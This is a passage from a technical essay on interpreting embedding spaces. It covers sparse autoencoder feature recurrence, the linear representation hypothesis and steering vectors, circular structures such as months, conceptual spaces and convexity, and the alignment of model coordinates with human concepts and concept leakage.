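Real autoencoders are too small to contain every feature and reproduce vectors only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second result, the recovery principle. If a dictionary has the right sparsity and nearly the lowest possible error, it approximately recovers every feature that is common enough compared with all the features that don't fit in it. Common features should then reappear in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries trained on other texts. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size.

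They tested these predictions on two text embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 units trained on 90 million texts. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7.

Of the directions in the 4,096-unit autoencoders, 72.6 percent for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. When the training texts differed, pairs of 16,384-unit autoencoders shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. Principal components of the same data usually shared almost none and never more than 15 percent. Larger autoencoders were also better at recovering both broad and narrow categories, such as families of species and their members, and the two largest sizes did best.

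These results go against the view that larger autoencoders merely split features into narrower ones. In one case, the ability to detect words starting with "a" declined as the autoencoder grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The decline disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active units as the largest. Some feature splitting may therefore result from too few active units, which would be a reason for caution when shortening vectors to make them easier to read.

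The evidence that atoms exist is weaker than the evidence that common features recur. Nearly 30 percent of the directions in the 4,096-unit autoencoders had no consistent match. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron autoencoders, about 11,000 features, or roughly 8 percent of each, had closely matching activity. Frequent patterns in text could produce stable units even if language had no unique set of basic features. Common units also recurred more often across random seeds in Song and colleagues' experiments, so common features were the most reliable in both lines of research.

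Hierarchies cause another problem. If every penguin is a bird, the penguin feature is never active without the bird feature, so the features aren't $K$-rich. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_{\text{bird}}\, a_{\text{bird}} + z_{\text{penguin}}\, a_{\text{penguin}} = (z_{\text{bird}} + \lambda z_{\text{penguin}})\, a_{\text{bird}} + z_{\text{penguin}}\,(a_{\text{penguin}} - \lambda a_{\text{bird}}).$$

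If the activations are 1 for bird and 0.5 for penguin, setting $\lambda = 1$ raises the bird activation to 1.5 without changing the total. Both versions classify the same inputs as birds and penguins, but they differ in the bird activation and the penguin direction. In such cases, a feature's presence is more reliable than its exact value.

### Does interpretability require uniqueness?

Unique coordinates aren't enough for interpretability. Saving the random seed makes a word2vec table reproducible on the same software and hardware, but it doesn't make the coordinates easier to read. The same is true of fixing a few context vectors in advance. Both are conventions, like putting north at the top of a map. Leemann et al. and Peng et al. want the coordinates to match the factors that actually produced the data, which is a stronger requirement. Even then, a person might not recognise a factor.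 For example, non-breaking spaces turned up in one of Zobnin's components because they are a real regularity in Russian Wikipedia, but most readers wouldn't think of them.

Whether the coordinates need to be unique depends on the claim. One particular table can be read if its coordinates are clear, even if another set of axes would be equally clear. The four-word table can have an animal coordinate and a colour coordinate, or a single contrast between animals and colours, and neither is wrong. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly reports that several explanations of how a neural network computes its answers fitted the same network's behaviour. The paper discusses whether it might be enough that an explanation lets researchers predict or control that behaviour.

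Leemann and colleagues argue that concept discovery should be identifiable, because we have no reason to trust a method elsewhere if it can't recover known factors. The argument is persuasive for claims about what an embedding itself contains. If one researcher says that word2vec has a coordinate for gender and another researcher's equally good run has none, the first researcher's claim was about one set of axes rather than about word2vec.

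The same distinction applies to classifiers. Suppose a classifier has a coefficient of 5 on the original animal coordinate and 0 on the colour coordinate. After the 45-degree rotation, coefficients of 3.54 and 3.54 give identical predictions. The classifier therefore ignores the second coordinate only on the original axes, but the word "red" adds nothing to the score on either set of axes, because $3.54 \times (-1.41) + 3.54 \times 1.41 = 0$. An auditor can rely on the statement about "red" without knowing how the axes were chosen. A statement about a coordinate needs to include the rule used to select that coordinate and evidence that the same rule would select it again.

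## Concepts as directions or regions

Changing the axes of a word embedding changes the words' coordinates but can leave relations between words intact. If "queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man", any invertible linear transformation keeps the two differences equal. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions in the space, which need not line up with any axis. A tradition from cognitive science instead treats a concept as a region of a space.

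### How word counts produce analogies

The best-known example of a direction is the analogy

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen},$$

where each word stands for its vector. Rearranging it gives queen − king ≈ woman − man, so a single direction seems to represent the change from male to female. The word2vec objective mentions neither gender nor analogies, so the regularity has to come from the word counts.

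An early explanation used ratios of probabilities, as GloVe does. If "beard" is three times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it should also be about three times as likely near "man" as near "woman". If the two ratios were equal for every word, and the table had enough coordinates to reproduce all the counts, the analogy would follow. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that this leaves open how closely the ratios must match and how many coordinates are enough. They address both questions with a simplified model of a vocabulary.

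In the model, each word is a list of attributes such as "female" and "royal", coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each attribute affects which words occur together independently of the others, so the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest case, attribute $k$ contributes $1+s_k$ if two words have the same value and $1-s_k$ if they differ, where $s_k$ measures the attribute's influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

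$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = c + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \alpha_i^k \alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

Here $\alpha_i^k$ is word $i$'s value on attribute $k$, and $c$ is the same for every pair of words. If each word's coordinate for attribute $k$ is $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_i^k$, inner products reproduce this sum apart from $c$.

Suppose $s$ is 0.5 for "female" and 0.8 for "royal". The coordinates are then ±0.74 and ±1.05, so "man" is at (−0.74, −1.05), "woman" at (0.74, −1.05), "king" at (−0.74, 1.05) and "queen" at (0.74, 1.05). King − man + woman is exactly (0.74, 1.05), the position of "queen".

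The logarithm is essential. Without it, the ratio for two words with gender values $g, g'$ and royalty values $r, r'$ is

$$(1+s_g gg')(1+s_r rr') = 1 + s_g gg' + s_r rr' + s_g s_r (gr)(g'r').$$

The last term requires an extra coordinate for the product of gender and royalty, which is −0.63 for "king" and "woman" and 0.63 for "man" and "queen". On this coordinate, king − man + woman comes to −1.90, far from the 0.63 of "queen". When Korchinski and colleagues used Wikipedia counts and 19,544 standard analogy questions to test this effect, tables fitted to logarithms consistently did better than those fitted to the raw ratios.

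Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, but analogies can work in the model without them all. In a version with 12 attributes and 4,096 possible words, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15 percent of the words and added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well, although dropping the other words removed more than 97 percent of the co-occurrence matrix.

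The model also explains why Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that analogies still work even if "king" never appears near "queen", or "man" near "woman", in the training text. The direction from male to female depends on how all the other words divide between male and female contexts, so deleting a few counts barely changes it. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on the Wikipedia counts. Because the direction is a statistical summary of the whole vocabulary, it can also include patterns such as words for certain jobs occurring mostly near male words.

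The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in a hierarchy. Analogies are also less reliable than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe's accuracy was 75 percent on the original type of test but below 30 percent on BATS, a larger collection of relations. An embedding that has a direction for gender therefore may not have one for another relation.

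### Difference vectors, probes and steering

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) defined it formally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as anything about a text that one can change in isolation, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. They consider only concepts with two values and define each by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for gender.

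Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary regardless of the other's value. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both.

Park and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers mean when they call a concept linear:

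1. **Difference vectors.** The differences between the two members of each pair all point in the same direction.
2. **Probing.** A linear classifier, or probe, can read the concept's value from the model's vectors.
3. **Steering.** Adding a certain vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone.

To connect these meanings, they look at the last step of a language model. The model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. Word2vec has a similar arrangement, since it multiplies a vector for the centre word by a separate vector for its neighbour. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

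$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The difference vector is therefore also a probe. If all the gender differences point the same way, one direction works for every pair. A gender probe trained on examples might partly detect French if the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, but the difference vector would not.

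Steering usually needs another vector. Suppose the four output words have these vectors:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" against "king" by 1, so the output becomes more French as well as more female. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged, so (1, −1) is the steering vector for gender.

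### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues relate the two vectors by replacing the ordinary inner product with

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top M v,$$

where they choose the matrix $M$ so that separable concepts are at right angles. For the four words above, one suitable choice is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then zero, and multiplying the gender difference (1, 0) by $M$ gives the steering vector (1, −1). Park and colleagues proved that this holds in general if there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

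Nobody could list enough concepts to find $M$ directly for a real model. Park and colleagues instead assume that knowing the value of a randomly chosen vocabulary word on one concept gives little information about its value on a separable one. For example, knowing that a word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors as $M$, which amounts to whitening the space. For the four words, this inverse is four times the matrix above, so it gives the same right angles. The assumption still leaves one free number for each coordinate, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers.

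They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For each concept, they left out one word pair, averaged the differences between the words in the other pairs, and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

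The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. Park and colleagues could also steer the model's predictions. Its most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king", but when they added enough of the gender steering vector, "queen" moved to first place and "king" dropped out of the top five.

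The finding that most separable concepts are nearly at right angles is weaker evidence than it appears. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict it. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.06 of zero, and whitening can make unrelated vectors even closer to perpendicular. The steering results are more convincing because random directions would be unlikely to replace "king" with "queen".

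The definition also covers only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no obvious word pairs and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different chess pieces. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They represent such a concept as a vector with a definite length and a set of categories as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. They tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

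### Which changes leave a direction the same?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. They consider a claim about a representation incomplete until it specifies the kind of object, the procedure that finds it, the property it supposedly has, and the group of transformations that change only how the representation is described. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and a group action specifies what each transformation does to an object.

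They impose two conditions. First, extracting a direction from the transformed table must give the same result as extracting it from the original table and then transforming the direction. In symbols, $F(TX) = T\,F(X)$, where $X$ is the table, $T$ is a permitted transformation and $F$ is the extraction procedure. Second, the transformation must not change whether the claim about the direction is true. The group of permitted transformations must also include every transformation that leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

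Suppose the four words start at simpler positions, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). The transformation from $(x, y)$ to $(x+y, y)$ turns this table into the earlier one. In each table, the gender difference is the same in English and French. But the gender and language directions are at right angles in the simpler table and have a cosine of 0.71 in the earlier one.

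In the simpler table, the probe (1, 0) for gender gives 0 for male words and 1 for female ones. After the transformation, the probe has to be (1, −1) to give the same answers, although the gender difference is still (1, 0). In general, if a matrix $A$ transforms the words, a difference vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and Yao and colleagues note that researchers often treat them as the same kind of direction.

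Different claims about directions therefore hold under different changes:

| Claim | Any invertible transformation | Rotation and overall scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two word pairs have equal differences | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Two directions are at right angles | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| A difference vector has a length of 2 | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| A word has a 3 on coordinate 57 | May fail | May fail | May fail |

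Yao and colleagues consider a claim stronger the more transformations it stays true under. Word2vec's objective without a penalty allows any invertible linear transformation, which preserves equal differences between vectors but can change angles. Equal differences can therefore be a property of what word2vec learned, but a right angle between gender and royalty can be one only if the researcher also justifies a choice of inner product. The standard analogy test picks the word with the highest cosine to king − man + woman, so stretching the space can also change its answer if the match isn't exact.

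The angles between word vectors in a trained embedding table are facts about that particular table. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want anyone who generalises from one table to show that the result recurs across training runs. The evidence for word2vec is mixed, since Guillot and colleagues found stable similarity scores across runs but unstable nearest neighbours.

Another objection is that the proposal only renames assumptions that researchers already make. But the dispute over right angles in LLaMA-2 suggests that stating an assumption explicitly lets others test it. After Park and colleagues stated their inner product, critics could check whether it produced right angles between unrelated concepts.

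### Circles, spirals and missing directions

Directions are popular but not universal. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They distinguish a strong version, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which this is true of some features. Several structures contradict the strong version:

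| Structure | Feature | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Gender, translation, sentiment of film reviews, latitude and longitude | LLaMA-2, GPT-2, Pythia and others |
| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA-3 8B |
| Concentric layers | A token's position in the text | A recurrent network |
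| No linear relation found | Relations that are rare in the training text, such as company and chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

The weak version has the opposite problem, because nobody can refute it. If a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one model, one place in the model, one feature and one set of test inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

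$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ is the vector for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error that the researcher accepts. A separate experiment has to show that the model uses the feature, because a probe can find information that plays no part in the model's output.

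Whether a probe finds a linear representation can depend on how researchers define the feature. Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. The model represented the board linearly from the point of view of the player about to move.

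Curved structures also occur in ordinary word embeddings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trained word embeddings on Wikipedia and found the months arranged in a circle. They attribute this to a symmetry in how often words occur together. For two months, this frequency, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so it is about the same for January and March as for June and August.

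A table of such values for the twelve months has a special form, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Here the largest two complete one cycle per year, so month $t$ lies near

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/12),\ \sin(2\pi t/12)\big),$$

which is a point on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Years in history follow a similar rule but don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

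If an embedding places the twelve months evenly around a circle, a 30-degree rotation moves each month to the next. No fixed difference vector can do this, because the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, and the twelve steps average to zero. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) similarly models negation and politeness in sentence embeddings as rotations instead of fixed differences.

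Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can still recover a position along such a curve, with an error that shrinks as the probe uses more principal components. In Wikipedia embeddings, linear probes could recover a year from its vector. Years are therefore linear in the probing sense, even though the step from one year to the next keeps changing direction.

The circle of months is as robust as the gender direction, and for the same reason. Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months from counts for 25,000 words, and the months still fell in the right order around a circle in a 1,000-coordinate table. (They left out "May", which is also a common verb.) The order survived because many other words carry seasonal information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Karkada and colleagues could recover the order of the months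 from a few strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

Even so, directions may account for most of what people can interpret in language models. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) separated models' internal activity into linear and curved parts, using a difference in how each can change. Changing the amount of a linear feature moves the activity along the feature's own vector, whereas movement around a circle is at right angles to the line from the centre. They found that the linear part held most of the content that a decoding tool could turn into words, with exceptions in tasks known to involve curved structures.

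Categories such as "animal" raise a further difficulty because they have many members, including cats, herring and wasps, whereas negation has only two values. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating such concepts inside four language models. They picked random points from the shape each method found, used them to alter the model's activity, and checked the resulting text. Points from a good shape for "animal" should make the model write about many different animals and nothing else.

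Affine subspaces, which are flat surfaces that don't have to pass through zero, did better than single directions. Much of the advantage came from the surface's location, which was centred on the average of the examples, so the position of a category's vectors seems to matter as well as their direction. But no method consistently did better than prompting the model to write about the concept.

### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

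The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a theory of concepts as regions of a conceptual space, mainly to describe human thought. The space is built from quality dimensions such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch, examples that *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) takes from Gärdenfors. Some dimensions are integral, meaning that an object can't have a value on one without a value on another. For instance, a colour with a hue must also have a brightness. Integral dimensions together form a domain, such as colour. Weight and pitch are separable, because an object can have a weight without having a pitch.

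A natural property, such as "red", is a convex region of one domain. A region $C$ is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points:

$$x, z \in C \;\Rightarrow\; tx + (1-t)z \in C \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

If two shades are red, every shade between them must also be red. "Red or green" does not meet this condition because there are yellow shades between red and green. A full concept such as "apple" combines properties from several domains, including colour, shape and taste, with weights for how much each domain matters.

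According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors supports convexity with experiments on how people divide up colours and with the fact that convex regions are easy to learn. Convexity also fits prototype theory, which says that people judge category members by their similarity to a typical example. *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) notes that a convex region allows some members to be more central than others. If distance is measured in a straight line and each thing belongs to the category with the nearest prototype, every category is convex.

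Whether one point lies between two others depends on how one measures distance. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) considers Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. Under this measure, the only convex sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

This is a problem for concepts whose properties are correlated. *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) uses Manhattan distance to combine domains and gives the example of children, who get taller as they get older. A box that includes a one-year-old who is 75 centimetres tall and a twelve-year-old who is 150 centimetres tall also includes a one-year-old who is 150 centimetres tall. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) therefore defines a weaker condition, star-shapedness, which requires a region to contain everything between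 its central points and its other members, but not necessarily everything between any two members. The region for children can then follow the diagonal from small and young to tall and old.

### Convexity in a word table

Some of the structures researchers have found in language models are convex. A linear probe divides the space in two with a flat boundary, so each side is convex. The polytopes of Park et al. and the affine subspaces in *MAXBENCH* are also convex. The circle of months is not convex, because the midpoint between January and July is the circle's empty centre. It would be convex only if one measured distance along the circle.

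Any invertible linear transformation preserves convexity under straight-line distance, because a point between two others stays between them. This convexity can therefore be a property of what word2vec learned, as equal differences can. Even a rotation can destroy convexity under Manhattan distance, because the sides of a rotated box may no longer be parallel to the axes. Manhattan convexity makes sense only if the axes already mean something, as temperature and pitch do.

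In a word table, however, ordinary convexity is too easy to satisfy. Şenel and colleagues' categories average 91 words. Any 91 vectors lie in a flat slice of at most 90 dimensions, and in a 300-coordinate table, other words are very unlikely to lie in that slice. The smallest convex region around the 91 words will therefore usually contain no other word, even if the 91 are chosen at random. Probes have the same weakness, because a linear probe using 300 coordinates can separate almost any two lists totalling 301 words or fewer.

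Colour has only three dimensions and a continuous range of shades, so regions of colour can easily fail to be convex. For word vectors, a fair test would estimate a region from some bird words and check whether it contains other bird words but not "bat" or "aeroplane". Random lists of words should fail this test. Appapogu and colleagues' check for coverage is similar, since a good shape for "animal" should produce animals missing from the examples.

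### Can a person read a direction or a region?

These definitions describe the form a concept could take in a model, but none requires that people be able to recognise it. Word pairs with parallel differences would satisfy Park and colleagues' definition even if they followed a rule no person would ever notice. A convex region could likewise contain words that people see no reason to group together.

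Researchers usually deal with this by starting from a concept they already have. When they pick "king" and "queen", they know what the resulting direction is supposed to mean. The survey ratings that Kozlowski and colleagues used are some evidence that such directions agree with people's judgements. But this method can confirm only concepts that somebody thought to look for, and the Othello probes show how easily people can look for the wrong one. Finding the important directions from the space itself requires a further rule such as sparsity, which is the basis of the atomic-features theorem.

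Conceptual spaces avoid this difficulty because their dimensions are assumed to be qualities that people perceive. A person can therefore understand what the axes mean before anyone defines a region. Word2vec's axes have no such meaning, and finding a convex region in the space doesn't give them one.

An experiment could test whether people can read a direction or a region. For a direction, researchers would show people three pairs of words that differ along it, such as "king" and "queen", and ask them to complete a fourth pair. If their answers matched the word that the direction leads to, and matched less often for random directions, people could read that direction. For a region, researchers would show people several of its words and ask which words on a new list belong with them.

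Directions do have one clear benefit for someone using a classifier. If a linear classifier has coefficients $\beta$ and every gender pair has the same difference $v$, replacing a male word with its female counterpart always changes the score by $\beta\cdot v$. With coefficients of (3, 1) on the table of four words, the scores are 0 for "king", 3 for "queen", 4 for "roi" and 7 for "reine", so the change is 3 in both languages. Transforming the table doesn't affect this result if the coefficients change to match. An auditor could use the change in score to check for gender bias without interpreting any coordinate. In real tables the differences are only roughly equal, so the auditor would need to calculate the change for many pairs and report how much it varies.

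## Matching coordinates to a person's concepts

A direction or region can exist in a word table without anyone recognising it, but in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) hold that a representation is interpretable only to a particular person, and only if the person and the machine can use it to communicate. For example, an explanation that mentions "intraepithelial" tissue may be clear to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. On this view, a coordinate is interpretable if it matches one of the person's concepts well enough to be given that concept's name. Marconato and colleagues call this match "alignment", a different sense of the word from making AI systems follow human intentions.

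Their framework allows any kind of input, including text, but their examples are mostly images and they do not discuss word tables, so the word examples that follow extend the framework.

### Two observers

In the framework, factors in the world produce an input, such as when the shape, colour and position of an object produce an image. A machine and a person both receive this image. The machine converts it into coordinates $M_1, M_2, \dots$, and the person converts it into concepts $H_1, H_2, \dots$, which have names such as "colour" and "shape".

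A person's concepts can differ from the factors that produce the input. A colour-blind person may not see a difference between two wavelengths that affect the image. Few people understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but almost anyone can recognise that it is red. A method that recovers the true factors, as independent component analysis tries to do, may therefore find coordinates that a particular person can't name.

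In a word table, the machine's coordinates for a word are the numbers in its row. The person's concepts are judgements about the word, such as how royal or how male "king" is.

### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues imagine a person who has a knob for each concept and a screen that shows the machine's coordinates. If turning up the "size" knob steadily raises one coordinate, and no other knob changes it, the person can call that coordinate "size".

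Turning a knob is an intervention, written $do(H_i \leftarrow h_i)$, which sets a variable to a value regardless of what normally determines it. Interventions can give different results from observations. Suppose 8 of 20 male words and 2 of 20 female words are royal. A coordinate that is 1 for royal words and 0 for all others averages 0.4 for the male words and 0.1 for the female words, although it measures only royalty. Turning the maleness knob while royalty stays fixed would not change the coordinate.

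In the simplest case, the person can change each concept without affecting the others, although the concepts may be correlated in the data. The coordinates are then aligned if each one has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big),$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the concept that belongs to coordinate $j$, $\mu_j$ is a function and $N_j$ is independent random noise. There are two conditions:

1. **One concept per coordinate.** While concept $\pi(j)$ stays fixed, coordinate $j$ does not respond to forced changes in anything else. Each concept also has at least one coordinate.
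2. **A steady relation.** As the concept increases, the coordinate's average value always rises or always falls.

A concept can have several coordinates, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) uses an idea similar to the second condition. A model's concept of size matches a person's if changes that the person judges to increase size, such as enlarging an apple, also raise the model's score for size.

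### Disentanglement secures only the first condition

A representation is disentangled if each coordinate responds to at most one underlying factor. Marconato and colleagues test this with a measure that builds on work by Suter and colleagues from 2019:

$$\mathrm{EMPIDA}(H_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{h_i}\Big[\max_{h_{-i}} d\big(p(M_j \mid do(H_i \leftarrow h_i)),\; p(M_j \mid do(H_i \leftarrow h_i, H_{-i} \leftarrow h_{-i}))\big)\Big].$$

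Here $H_{-i}$ stands for all the concepts except $H_i$, and $d$ measures the difference between two distributions. With one concept held fixed, the formula gives the largest change in the coordinate that can result from forcing the other concepts to particular values. The representation is disentangled if every coordinate has some concept for which the result is zero. Marconato and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the first condition.

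A coordinate can be disentangled and still not match a person's concept. Suppose a coordinate is 0.9 for "boiling", 0.6 for "hot", 0.1 for "lukewarm", 0.6 for "cold" and 0.9 for "freezing". It depends only on temperature, so it is disentangled, and its top words would do well in a word intrusion test. But a reader who called it "heat" would misunderstand a classifier that gives it a positive coefficient, because "freezing" would raise the score as much as "boiling".

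A steady rise makes sense only for concepts with an order. For categories, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) instead requires each learned concept to match one true concept, apart from a reversible relabelling that the classifier must undo. A model could represent the digit 3 as "7", for example, if it represented no other digit that way. Disentanglement then makes it possible to work out exactly which learned concept corresponds to which true one.

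Training a model to give correct answers does not guarantee either kind of match. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' examples, a model sees two handwritten digits and decides whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The model can get them all right by recording only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second number from the first. It then never learns to tell 3 from 7, and it fails on even–odd pairs. In the experiments, existing methods often failed to prevent such shortcuts, even when combined with several remedies. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) similarly argues that the same generative model can learn completely different concepts, which need not include the "colour" and "size" that a user wants to control.

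### A royalty coordinate with some maleness in it

Consider a coordinate equal to a word's royalty plus 0.3 times its maleness:

| Word | Royalty | Maleness | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| prince | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| queen | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| princess | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| man | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| carrot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top four words are all royal, and anyone could pick out "carrot" as the intruder. Most people would name the coordinate "royalty". But going from "king" to "queen", which changes only maleness, lowers the coordinate by 0.3, and this violates the first condition. If royalty and maleness are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $d$ is the difference between means, the measure above gives 0.15 for royalty and 0.5 for maleness. Royalty is the better match, but neither value is zero.

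When a classifier adds up word vectors, five occurrences of "man" contribute more to this coordinate (1.5) than one "king" (1.3). A classifier with a positive coefficient on "royalty" would therefore score a text containing "man" five times as more royal than one containing "king" once. The coordinate's name is misleading in much the same way as Templeton's "shall", but looking up the top words would not reveal the problem.

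### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when coordinates contain information about a concept they are not supposed to represent. In Marconato and colleagues' example, a model learns the shape and size of white figures that are always in the centre of the image. The figures then move towards the top-right or bottom-left corner, and a classifier has to tell which from the shape and size coordinates alone. If it does better than chance, those coordinates must contain information about position.

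For coordinates without noise, the amount of leakage is

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid M)\big] - \max_r \mathbb{E}\big[\log r(Y)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $q$ is a classifier that sees the coordinates and $r$ is one that does not. Suppose the task is to predict gender for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", all equally likely, from the royalty coordinate. Without it, the best a classifier can do is give each gender a probability of one half, for an average log-probability of $-0.69$. With it, a flexible classifier can always be right, because the four words have four different values. The leakage is therefore 0.69, the most possible for this task.

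A classifier with a single cut-off would get only three of the four words right. The leakage would still be 0.69 if the coordinate contained 0.001 times maleness instead of 0.3 times, although so little maleness would hardly change a linear classifier's score. The measure shows whether the information is available to the best possible classifier, which can differ greatly from how much it affects a particular one.

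Marconato and colleagues proved that aligned coordinates have no leakage. If having fur or a tail does not distinguish cats from dogs, coordinates aligned with "fur" and "tail" cannot distinguish them either. Contrary to what they also argue, coordinates with no leakage can still contain information about the other concept, because that information may be useless for the chosen task. If figures are equally likely to appear anywhere in a square, knowing how far a figure is towards the bottom right does not help to predict whether it is nearer the top-right or bottom-left corner. A coordinate that contained this information would have no leakage but would still violate the first condition.

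Most tests of leakage use concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first predict concepts such as "black wings" and then use these predictions to choose an answer. *CBM-Bench* (2026) scores concept $i$ by

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(c_i, y) - I(c_i^*, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the predicted concept, $c_i^*$ is its true value and $y$ is the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer. A low score doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its answers. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM scored 0.0017 on this kind of leakage, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

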